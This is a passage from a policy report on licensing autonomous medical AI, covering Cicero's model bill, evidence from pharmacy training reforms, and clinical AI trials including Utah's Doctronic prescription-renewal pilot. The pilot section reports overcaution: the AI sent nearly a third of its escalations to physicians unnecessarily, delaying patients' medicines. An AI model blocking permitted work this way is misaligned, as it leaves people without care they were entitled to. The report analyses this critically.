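3. If they miss that deadline, the company can swear, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, bonding, safety and reporting. It then automatically gets a provisional licence for 90 days, or until the state decides, if that comes sooner.

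Cicero wants to stop officials from blocking an application by failing to act on it. This does happen, and a deadline is a fair remedy. But automatic approval is a poor penalty for missing the deadline, because patients bear the risk of the officials' delay. The threat of perjury may stop a company from lying about its insurance, but it doesn't protect patients from a company that is honestly mistaken about its product's safety.

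A program that sees 500 patients a day would see 45,000 in the 90 days before the automatic licence ran out. Utah also gives Ruth a conditional licence while it waits for her fingerprint results, but only after she has finished her rotations and passed her examinations. A safer default would let the company run its AI with a clinician approving each decision until the state replied. The company could still collect evidence, and officials would still have a deadline.

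### Limits on regulators

A new rule that materially restricts what AI providers can do, or makes it harder for them to enter the market, would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block it. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy, but could loosen a rule without a vote. The governor appoints the board and can dismiss any member at any time. Four members are licensed health workers, four are experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration, and one represents the public.

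The January version, Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, had an independent 11-member board, with seats reserved for a physician, a nurse, a pharmacist and a psychologist. The August version leaves final decisions on licences to the director and guarantees no seat to a physician or pharmacist.

Cicero says the two-thirds rule stops professions from shielding themselves from competition. Worrying about that is reasonable, given that the AMA's definition of a qualified human would exclude pharmacists and nurse practitioners. But much of the evidence that an AI is dangerous will come from patients it has already harmed, so regulators would often have to wait for injuries before tightening a rule. They could act sooner against a single company by suspending its licence.

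Under Cicero's law, other licensing boards could not restrict a licensed AI provider. Landi reports that the medical boards' federation could affect the whole industry if states adopt its recommendations, but the medical board in a state with Cicero's law couldn't impose them. States would also generally have to accept an unrestricted licence from another state without repeating the provisional stage, unless the other state's rules protected patients materially less. Most companies might therefore apply first in a lenient state.

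### Who pays for early mistakes

Each company would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for how many patients the AI sees, and a bond of at least $50,000. It would also name a physician as medical director, though the post alone wouldn't make her liable for the AI's decisions.

In return, the bill caps non-economic damages, such as those for pain and disability, while a company is in the sandbox. Each state would set the cap, which wouldn't apply to gross negligence or to economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages. The cap would therefore limit compensation most for retired people and others with no wages to lose. It would also protect companies when regulators knew least about their products. Bressman and colleagues would instead shift more liability to developers as their AI gains autonomy.

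Patients of a fully autonomous AI would have to be warned about the cap on damages, but someone with no other way to get treatment is hardly free to refuse. If a state thinks early access benefits everyone, it could leave damages uncapped and subsidise the companies' insurance, so that taxpayers share the cost with the people who get hurt.

The bill requires companies to keep a copy of every version of their AI for two years so that an investigator can replay a decision. However, it exempts components the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, and in many products that will be the component that made the decision.

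### Where the bills stand

The two states that considered the Cicero bill in 2026, Iowa and Idaho, did not pass it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Iowa's version went to a committee on 18 March (BillTrack50, *IA HSB766*, 2026), and Idaho's appeared a week later (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 945*, 2026). Some of the opposition came from people who normally dislike regulation. In *House Bill 945*, written for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, Miller (2026) scored Idaho's bill at minus six and objected to its new board and licensing scheme.

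The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators. Its *Clinical AI Services Act* is nearly identical to Cicero's August text, with the same 90-day deadline, automatic licence and two-thirds rule. In June 2026 it was still a draft awaiting a vote. ALEC's approval would mainly help the bill reach more legislatures, and Nonalgorithmic expects several to consider AI licences in 2027.

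The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a much shorter bill, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law. A state would have to authorise the AI, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or otherwise authorise it. The bill contains no supervised period and no rules on liability, but it is stricter than Cicero's in one way, since Cicero offers a class of licence to services that don't rely on FDA clearance. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House sent it to its Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

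### The argument that doctors make good AI worse

Another argument for autonomy would apply even if every patient had a doctor. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better than a doctor at a task, they say, asking the doctor to correct it is likely to make care worse.

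Advocates of early autonomy rely mainly on an analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person to an AI improved results when the person was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives their two explanations: experts tend to override good advice from a machine, and doctors who rely on AI lose some of the skill they would need to check it.

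For this to justify removing the doctor from a particular task, several things have to be true:

- **The AI is better than the doctor at that task, with those patients.** Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and Southwick quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's verdict that the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).
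- **The doctor can't tell when to overrule it.** A doctor who is worse than the AI overall may still spot one kind of mistake reliably, such as a dose that makes no sense for a child.
- **The mistakes she adds are as harmful as the ones she prevents.** Suppose an AI gets 100 of 10,000 renewals wrong. A doctor catches 40 of those but wrongly blocks 60 good renewals, so the total rises to 120. If the 40 would have put people in hospital and the 60 only delayed a prescription by a day, the patients are still better off with her.
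- **The check has no other purpose.** A legislature might want a doctor involved so that the patient has someone to question, even at some cost in accuracy.

The first of these is the most likely to come true soon, because AI keeps improving. But someone has to establish it for each task, for example by running the AI silently for a period and tracking patient outcomes. The JAMA argument therefore supports ending supervision once the AI has proved better, but not skipping it. The licensing plan that Emanuel published with Bergman and Wachter in April includes a supervised stage.

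Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding back real-world studies, which is a fair reply to people who demand real-world evidence first. A provisional licence could solve this problem if it required the studies and limited the number of patients until the results came in.

Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check their choice of studies carefully.

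The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, has asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026)). Most people probably wouldn't today, but they might change their minds if the AI missed fewer heart attacks.

In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) take the weakness of human checks more seriously and draw a different lesson from it. They describe a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is harmless when an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have a needless biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to justify her decision in writing, and the patient could be harmed if the AI was right. They argue that such checks shift responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors without reliably protecting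 patients. A regulator who accepted this argument could demand stronger evidence from the developer before launch, which would make an automatic licence harder to defend.

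## Whether the longer pharmacy degree improved practice

People who want a supervised deployment period for AI assume that supervised practice makes practitioners safer, or at least exposes unsafe ones. Pharmacy should be a good test of this, because several countries lengthened training for the whole profession. But most of the studies that followed measured opinions, paperwork or examination results, not harm to patients.

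### What a fair comparison needs

A good test would compare pharmacists with the longer and shorter degrees who do the same job for similar patients, and count how often each group misses a dangerous prescription. This comparison is hard to make fairly because students who choose a longer optional degree may be more able or more motivated to begin with, which would make the degree look more effective than it is. Where the degree is new, its holders are also younger and less experienced than their colleagues, which would make it look less effective.

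The shorter degree also lets its graduates start work a year earlier. In *Does a transition in education equate to a transition in practice?* (Chanakit, Low and colleagues, 2015), a Thai academic compared a sixth-year student who spends the year with an unprepared preceptor to a five-year graduate who spends it at work, and expected the two to differ in maturity. To find the best use of that year, researchers should compare a new PharmD graduate with a bachelor's graduate who has already worked for a year. But how the two compare on their first day of work also matters to patients, because the bachelor's graduate treats them on a full licence during that year.

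### Two degrees behind the same counter

Saudi Arabia licenses pharmacists with either a five-year bachelor's degree or a six-year PharmD, which includes more clinical practice. *Self-Reported Provision of Community Pharmacy Services and Perceived Barriers in Saudi Arabia* (Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 600 community pharmacists, 87 of whom had a PharmD. The pharmacists said how often they provided eight extra services, such as vaccination, blood-pressure checks and help with quitting smoking. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, nationality, customer numbers, location and type of pharmacy, the degree made no clear difference to how often pharmacists provided any of the eight.

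The workplace mattered more than the degree. The odds that a pharmacist ever checked blood pressure were more than three times as high outside Riyadh as inside it, and more than twice as high in chain pharmacies as in independent ones.

The survey also covered seven counselling practices, and the PharmD group did worse on two of them. About 84% said they counselled patients every time they dispensed a drug, compared with 93% of the bachelor's group. For detecting drug interactions and adverse reactions, the figures were 69% and 84%. These percentages are unadjusted, and the PharmD holders had fewer years of experience. The pharmacists also rated themselves, and better-trained pharmacists may be more aware of the interactions they miss.

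Alharbi and colleagues studied only 87 PharmD holders, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Their results still count against the idea that a longer degree changes pharmacists' daily work regardless of where they work.

The PharmD looks better in a test of knowledge. *Factors Associated with Psychotropic Medications Literacy among Community Pharmacists* found that pharmacists with a PharmD or another higher qualification, counted as one group, scored better on questions about psychiatric drugs, even after adjusting for experience and workload. Pharmacists who had studied antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs at pharmacy school also scored higher, and a school can add those classes without adding a year.

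### Opinions in Thailand

The change in supervised practice was clearer in Thailand. Its Pharmacy Council announced in 2008 that from 2014 it would license new graduates only if they had a six-year PharmD. The new degree required 2,000 hours of practice training, compared with 500 in the five-year bachelor's.

Between August and October 2013, Chanakit and colleagues interviewed 130 people about the change, including policymakers, teachers, students, doctors, nurses and patients. Many had a low opinion of the old degree. Several compared its graduates to a duck, which can fly, run and swim but does none of them well. Hospital pharmacists described PharmD graduates as ready to work and more confident with doctors and nurses. One doctor said these graduates helped adjust doses and follow up on side effects.

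Others were less impressed. A pharmacy technician saw no difference, because graduates of both programmes had the same job description. Community pharmacy employers thought the clinical track prepared students mainly for hospitals. An industrial track led to the same licence, and many of its graduates took better-paid jobs in community pharmacies. Their extra practice had not been in community pharmacy, and one academic said they "were not well trained" for it.

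The interviews can't show whether practice changed. They took place before the first all-PharmD classes graduated, when PharmD holders were still a small minority, most of whom had chosen the longer course. The researchers also picked patients whom PharmD pharmacists had recently served, so the patients' praise doesn't show that they would have liked other pharmacists less.

The same team surveyed hospital pharmacists at a conference that year and received 98 usable replies to 180 questionnaires (Chanakit, Low and colleagues, 2015, *Hospital pharmacists' perceptions of the suitability of doctor of pharmacy graduates*). About 77% of respondents thought PharmD graduates suited hospital work, but only 55% saw a difference in competence between them and bachelor's graduates. Nearly a quarter had never worked with a PharmD graduate, and 13 of the 98 had the degree themselves.

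Those who saw no difference gave an explanation that fits the Saudi results. Hospitals were short of pharmacists and had long prescription queues, so PharmD graduates spent their time dispensing like the other pharmacists. The extra 1,500 hours may have taught them to manage drugs on a ward, but hospitals benefit little from that skill if the graduates never work on wards.

### Japan's moving target

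Japan's first six-year pharmacy students graduated in 2012, long enough ago to test whether they do better than their predecessors. The evaluations already described covered earlier stages. Utsumi and colleagues asked students what they did on rotations, and the accreditor reviewed the schools. Takeda Mamiya explains how the curriculum developed but gives no results for graduates.

That history shows one reason the course is hard to evaluate. In 2013, a year after the first class graduated, Japan formally defined what a pharmacist should be able to do at graduation. In the same revision, it cut the national curriculum by about a quarter because universities were struggling to fit in their own courses. It rewrote the curriculum again in 2022. Two pharmacists with six-year degrees may therefore have had quite different training, and a researcher who compared them as one group with four-year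 graduates would be combining the results of several different courses.

### What trainees did on the wards in Kuwait

Kuwait University ran a two-year PharmD from 2016 to 2025 for people who already had a five-year bachelor's degree. The second year consisted of six rotations of six weeks each. Bayoud, Alghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Integration and Outcomes of Entrustable Professional Activities Performed by PharmD Trainees*, analysed forms on which 56 trainees recorded their work with 1,295 hospital patients between 2018 and 2021. Almost a third of the patients were in adult intensive care.

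The trainees recorded 2,437 activities, mostly reviewing patients' drug treatment, comparing lists of their medicines and checking prescriptions. They found 1,224 problems. The most common, at 17%, was a drug the patient had no apparent need for. Doses that were too high and doses that were too low together made up another 28%. The paper reports an average of two problems per patient, but its totals give slightly under one.

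Preceptors accepted 91% of the trainees' recommendations and rejected about 4%. The rest were modified, got no response or came too late. The acceptance rate is much like an agreement rate for AI, and it has the same weakness. The forms record only the problems that trainees noticed, so a dangerous interaction that a trainee overlooked would not lower the rate. Preceptors also knew whose work they were judging, and a cautious trainee might have written down only what her preceptor was likely to approve.

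The programme expected trainees to work without guidance by the end of each rotation, but Bayoud and colleagues don't report how many reached that level. They also didn't compare trainees with bachelor's pharmacists or track patients' outcomes. Their study is good evidence that trainees did real clinical work and found many things to correct, but it doesn't show that they needed the PharmD to do so. All of them had finished a pharmacy degree before starting the PharmD.

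Bayoud and colleagues also cite research on pharmacy services, including a study that linked medication histories taken by students to fewer emergency visits in the 30 days after discharge. Supporters of the PharmD often rely on results like these, but such studies usually compare patients who got a service with patients who didn't. Better results on a ward with a pharmacist are a reason to hire one, but they don't show whether the longer degree helped. Testing that would require comparing a ward whose pharmacist has a PharmD with one whose pharmacist has the shorter degree.

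### Examination results in the United States

The first-attempt pass rate on the national licensing examination has varied widely since the PharmD became compulsory. According to NABP, it fell by nine percentage points between the classes of 2014 and 2016, stayed between 86% and 88% until 2020, then fell by another nine points to 77% in 2022. It stayed about the same for the next two classes, then rose to 86.8% for the class of 2025.

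The pass rate for the class of 2025 may fall once its late candidates are counted. The class of 2024's rate was 77.5% in the ten-year list but 75.9% in NABP's *North American Pharmacist Licensure Examination Passing Rates for 2023-2025 Graduates* (2026), published three months later. The rate probably fell mainly because the newer report counts tests taken in 2025, and graduates who wait longer to sit the examination tend to do worse.

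None of this tests the switch from the bachelor's degree, because the graduates in these figures took the PharmD. It does show that something other than the degree can move results by nine points in two years. There are several candidates:

- **New schools.** *Falling pass rates on the NAPLEX signal an emerging crisis* links the decline partly to an expansion that began in 2000, just as the PharmD became compulsory. Schools founded after 2009 and those that fit the degree into three years seem to struggle most. Many of the three-year programmes are also new, so it is hard to tell whether speed or inexperience is the problem.
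- **Fewer students.** The number of first attempts fell from 14,449 for the class of 2019 to 11,136 for the class of 2024, according to ClinCalc's *NAPLEX First-Time Pass Rates* table. A school with empty places may admit students it would once have turned away. But the 2025 class was smaller still, at 9,869 so far, and did much better.
- **A harder pass.** NABP raised the standard after a review in September 2021, though it kept the passing score at 75, as NABP's Innovations magazine (2022) explains. A similar change in 2010 cut the pass rate by about two points, and the rate recovered the next year, according to Pharmacy Times' *Historic Trends Provide Context to 2016 NAPLEX and MPJE Performance Data*. A higher standard could explain part of the fall in 2022, but probably not three poor years in a row.
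- **The pandemic.** NABP's Innovations magazine (2023) connects a drop of roughly two to four points since 2020 with the move to remote teaching.
- **A new outline.** NABP reorganised the examination's content from 1 May 2025, shortly before much of that year's class would have taken it. It said that many questions would stay comparable, and it hasn't given the new outline as the reason for the rise.

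Schools tend to credit themselves when results improve. The University of Kentucky College of Pharmacy (2026) attributes a rise of 20.8 points in 2025 to its improved curriculum and student support. The national rate rose by about 11 points at the same time, so at least half of Kentucky's gain could have come from whatever raised the national rate.

The pass rate in Britain's summer registration exam made a similar jump, from 77% in 2025 to 83% in 2026 (Krol, 2026, *Summer registration exam pass rate highest since 2021*), although Britain had not lengthened its training.

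The differences between American schools are more informative than the national trend. Among schools with at least 30 candidates in the class of 2025, first-attempt pass rates ranged from 55% to 100%. ACPE requires all these schools to provide the same minimum number of supervised hours. Some of the gap reflects which students each school admits, and a written exam is a poor measure of what rotations teach. But a regulator who knew only that a graduate had completed her hours would know very little about whether she would pass.

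### What residencies say about readiness

ACPE wants graduates to be practice-ready, yet Knoer and colleagues reported in 2016 that hospitals increasingly required a residency as well. *Transitioning From Student to Resident* (Chandra, 2026) describes a first year of residency with rotations much like those in the degree, but with more accountability and a planned move towards independent practice. Hospital pharmacists therefore often move from supervised to independent work a year after they are licensed.

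Residencies may have spread partly because the PharmD doesn't prepare people for hospital work. Medina and colleagues expect new graduates to need a supervisor close by for the tasks on their list. But residencies could also have spread because hospital work has become harder, or because employers with plenty of applicants can ask for more. Graduates do compete for places. In Blalock's *Pharmacy residency match rate surpasses national average*, Campbell University celebrates its graduates' success in getting residencies, and a school can only beat the average if some applicants elsewhere miss out.

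The falling number of graduates will help show which of these explanations is right. Hospitals that drop the requirement once pharmacists become scarce were probably using it to choose among applicants, while those that keep it despite unfilled posts probably do find new graduates unready.

Residencies are less informative about community pharmacy, where new pharmacists can start work without one. State boards could check their complaint records to see whether community pharmacists make serious mistakes more often in their first year than in their third. A much higher rate in the first year would suggest that pharmacists are licensed too early.

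### What the evidence supports

The longer degree and its rotations together probably make new pharmacists better at clinical work in hospitals. Thai colleagues who had worked with both kinds of graduate often thought so, and students probably learned something from four times as much practice. There is much less reason to think the reform made the average patient safer. The Saudi survey found no clear effect on the services pharmacists provide, and many of the Thai pharmacists thought the pressure of dispensing cancelled out the difference in training.

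The case for supervised hours alone is weaker, because none of these studies separates their effect from that of the added classes. Thailand's PharmD, for example, also required at least 70 more course credits than the bachelor's. The wide gaps between American schools suggest that a minimum number of hours doesn't guarantee much by itself, though students at the weakest schools might do even worse without them.

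The new title has the least support as a cause of better practice. Pakistan replaced its four-year bachelor's degree with a five-year PharmD in 2003-04, and critics cited in *Current Status and Future Suggestions for Improving the Pharm. D Curriculum* called the new degree a "tag" because it lacked real clinical training. They gave an opinion without measuring anything, but their explanation is plausible, since renaming a degree doesn't train pharmacists to spot a wrong dose.

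### A study that would settle it

Researchers could still run a good test of the longer degree as a whole in Thailand. Schools there stopped offering the bachelor's degree after 2010, so students who entered just before and just after the change had much less choice about which degree they took. Researchers could compare pharmacists from both groups who work in the same hospitals, counting the errors that reached patients. They could compare them first at the same number of years after getting a licence, and then at the same number of years after starting university, to account for the bachelor's graduates' extra year at work.

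To test the effect of training hours alone, an American pharmacy school could randomly assign students to either 36 weeks of advanced rotations, the minimum ACPE requires, or the 48 weeks that clinical pharmacists asked for in the 1990s. This would not require a rule change. With employers' consent, researchers would then add test prescriptions containing errors to the graduates' ordinary work during their first licensed year, and intercept any the graduates missed before they reached a patient.

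The trial would need to be fairly large. If graduates with 36 weeks caught 80% of the planted errors and those with 48 weeks caught 85%, researchers would need about 900 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At ten errors per pharmacist, each group would need 90 pharmacists, or somewhat more because some pharmacists are consistently more careful than others. Two or three schools could supply them in a couple of years.

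## What trials and supervised pilots have shown about clinical AI

Researchers can compare how an AI system performs on stored cases with how it performs in a clinic, so it is easier with AI than with pharmacists to check whether supervised use exposes faults that tests miss.

### High scores on simulated cases

Some of the best test results come from Microsoft, which published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science* in October 2026. The AI and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. The AI's lead was smaller but still large on more typical emergency cases, where it scored 80%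 and the physicians 47%.

In a simulated case, the file contains an answer to most sensible questions, and the test results always come back. A real patient may play down her drinking or never go for the blood test.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Language models that received the full description named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was no better than a control group that used whatever source it liked. Many people left out important details or didn't pick the right answer from the several the model offered. Newer models may ask better questions, but testing them on complete descriptions can't show whether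 they do.

### A sepsis alarm that did worse outside the company

Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, also supplied them with the sepsis model that Bergman cites as a warning. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

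In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The area under the ROC curve was only 0.63. At an alert threshold Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

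A later study at the same health system suggests one reason. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reported a figure of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for serious infection. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so the higher figure overstated how well it could warn them.

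Supporters of a supervised period can fairly cite this history, but Wong and colleagues found the fault by comparing the model's scores with patients' records. Any hospital could have run the model silently for a few months and made the same comparison, without clinicians checking each case.

### Nairobi and Boston

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where many patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. In 2025 it tested AI Consult, a tool that reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible safety problem that the clinician must review, but the clinician still makes the decision.

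*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes a joint study by Penda and OpenAI of a tool that used OpenAI's model. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without the tool, across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. However, the researchers found no clear difference in how many patients said they had recovered.

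The tool didn't help much until Penda changed how its staff used it. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in more than a third of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. After Penda coached its staff and gave them feedback, the share fell to about a fifth. A test on stored notes would have shown whether the warnings were correct, but not that clinicians were ignoring them.

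AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot for taking histories and suggesting diagnoses, allows a more direct comparison between simulated tests and clinical use. In a 2025 study in Nature, AMIE and primary care doctors held text consultations with actors playing patients, and specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. In March 2026 Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported a study of 100 real patients, who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A safety supervisor watched each conversation live and never had to stop one.

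AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of these cases. Reviewers who didn't know which work was AMIE's rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors' overall, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. In tests with actors, AMIE had beaten doctors on nearly everything, while in the clinic it roughly tied with them. Some of that change is because the doctors had to type to the actors but could talk to the real patients and examine them.

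Both studies had encouraging results for AI that helps a clinician. However, the AI did not act alone in either study, and 100 patients are too few to reveal a rare but dangerous mistake. Utah's pilots are meant to go further.

### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. The office signed a contract with Doctronic in October 2025. Doctronic's service was running by December, according to Fortune (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

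In Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and their top diagnoses matched in 81%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these figures impressed the state's commerce department. But urgent care mostly deals with new problems, and treating those is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for six years.

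The full terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed even though its title calls it a draft. The AI may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and the list also includes birth control and vitamin E. The AI can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

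A patient whose blood-pressure tablets are running out would go through these steps:

1. She learns that she is dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state, and she creates a free account. An outside service verifies her identity.
2. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label, and the AI checks that the name on it is hers.
3. Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah clinician takes over.
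4. The AI asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about her other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. The AI recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. She can ask for a physician at any point.
6. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a label saying that an AI produced it. A pharmacist with doubts can send it to a Doctronic physician.

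The last step gives pharmacists a role in supervising the AI, but the patient's own doctor gets no alert about the renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

Utah's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic during the pilot for letting an AI authorise renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This suspends some of the professional discipline that doctors' groups consider essential. Patients can still sue, though Public Citizen considers lawsuits inadequate.

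### Two hundred and fifty patients, or 250 for each kind of drug

The contract divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives a renewal. For the next 1,000, a physician still reviews every decision, but the pharmacy can fill the prescription first. In the third phase, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. This phase also includes quarterly checks of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

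The signed contract twice gives the figure as 250 patients and never divides it by drug, but press reports often give a stricter rule. Fortune reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and Medical Economics (2026) reported the same for each drug class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives 250 patients, as the contract does. The press may have been describing an extra precaution that Doctronic or the state had in mind but that the contract doesn't require.

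The stricter rule would have been better. It would have required 250 reviews for each of the nine drug classes, or 2,250 in total, before any renewal went out unchecked. Only five of the 192 drugs on the list are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients asked for every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 requests would be for that class, which is very little evidence about some of the riskiest drugs on the list.

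The contract also doesn't require Doctronic to reach any particular figure on the measures it reports. The company must report how often physicians agree with the AI, how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, how many eligible requests the AI approves and, later, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human. A high number of approvals could mean that the system is efficient or that it is careless.

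Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, a company that offers psychiatric care, is clearer. The AI can renew maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must hand the patient to a human immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy. A fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce gives the numbers that Legion has to meet:

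| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients, no pass mark | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99% agreement |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

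Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. The company, the state and the public therefore know in advance what would count as failure, even if 250 requests are too few to rule out a rare, serious error.

### Doctronic's first five months

In May the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, all from phase one. They are easiest to follow with an imaginary 1,000 requests:

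- The AI would recommend renewing 720 (72%) and pass the other 280 to a physician.
- Of the 720, the first physician would agree with 655 (91%) and want more information, such as a laboratory result, about 65.
- A second physician would then look at those 65 and think that the AI already had enough information to renew about 43 of them. That brings the cases in which either physician agreed to 698 (97%).
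- Of the 280 that the AI passed on, physicians would judge 193 escalations appropriate (69%) and 87 overly cautious.

A fully autonomous system would have sent the 22 renewals that neither physician supported straight to the pharmacy. Some would probably have been harmless, since a missing test result often turns out to be normal.

The way cases were reviewed makes the 97% figure favorable to the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the second physician looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second physician had also checked the 655 renewals that the first approved, she might have objected to a few. The 91% figure is more useful, and both would fall short of the mark that Legion has to meet. Doctronic's earlier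 study had found 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, so the AI looked worse in supervised use than in its test, although the two tasks were different.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been honest, but they knew whose product they were judging, and their employer needs good results to move to the next phase. The state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and the published results give percentages without the number of cases. This omission is serious because 91% of 100 cases is much weaker evidence than 91% of 2,000.

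Some of the findings are useful anyway. Reviewers judged nearly a third of the escalations unnecessary, and each of these meant that a patient had to have a telehealth appointment before getting her tablets. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the AI office calling such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. It should be careful, because a more permissive AI would also approve some cases that physicians were right to take over.

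An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the possible harm no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk" in any case where its AI and physicians disagreed. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

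This is only mildly reassuring, because few serious incidents should happen in phase one anyway, when a physician approves every renewal. Some harms, such as kidney damage that a blood test would have caught, also take time to appear. The office had no solid evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard from people who liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages.

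### Faults that people found by reading the drug list

Some of the most important safety changes in the pilot came from critics who read the list of drugs, and not from the supervised cases. Clinical experts had already persuaded the state to remove several drugs before the launch. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards then objected publicly to some of those that remained. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed these changes in response:

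- **Flecainide**, a drug for irregular heartbeat, should come off the list.
- **Blood thinners** such as apixaban should require questions about bleeding, recent operations and other drugs before each refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results and regular visits.
- **Steroids** such as prednisone should need a physician's visit by day 60 for long-term use, and the AI should never renew a short course by itself.
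- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood-pressure drug, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

By July, several drugs had been removed from Doctronic's list, including one for irregular heartbeat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The same memo had defended the list by saying that it left out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. That defense is hard to reconcile with requiring laboratory tests for several drugs still on the list.

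A supervised period of 250 patients might never have exposed these problems, since few of those patients would have been taking flecainide. Outsiders could spot the problems because the contract and drug list were published. Any state that runs such a pilot should publish both before the first patient signs up.

The memo also addresses information the AI lacks. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full medical record would also show that her kidneys have got worse or that a hospital told her to stop a drug last month. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the full record, or hold a free telehealth visit, before any renewal. It rejected this because many patients have no usual doctor, including about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer both options and ask patients who refuse why.

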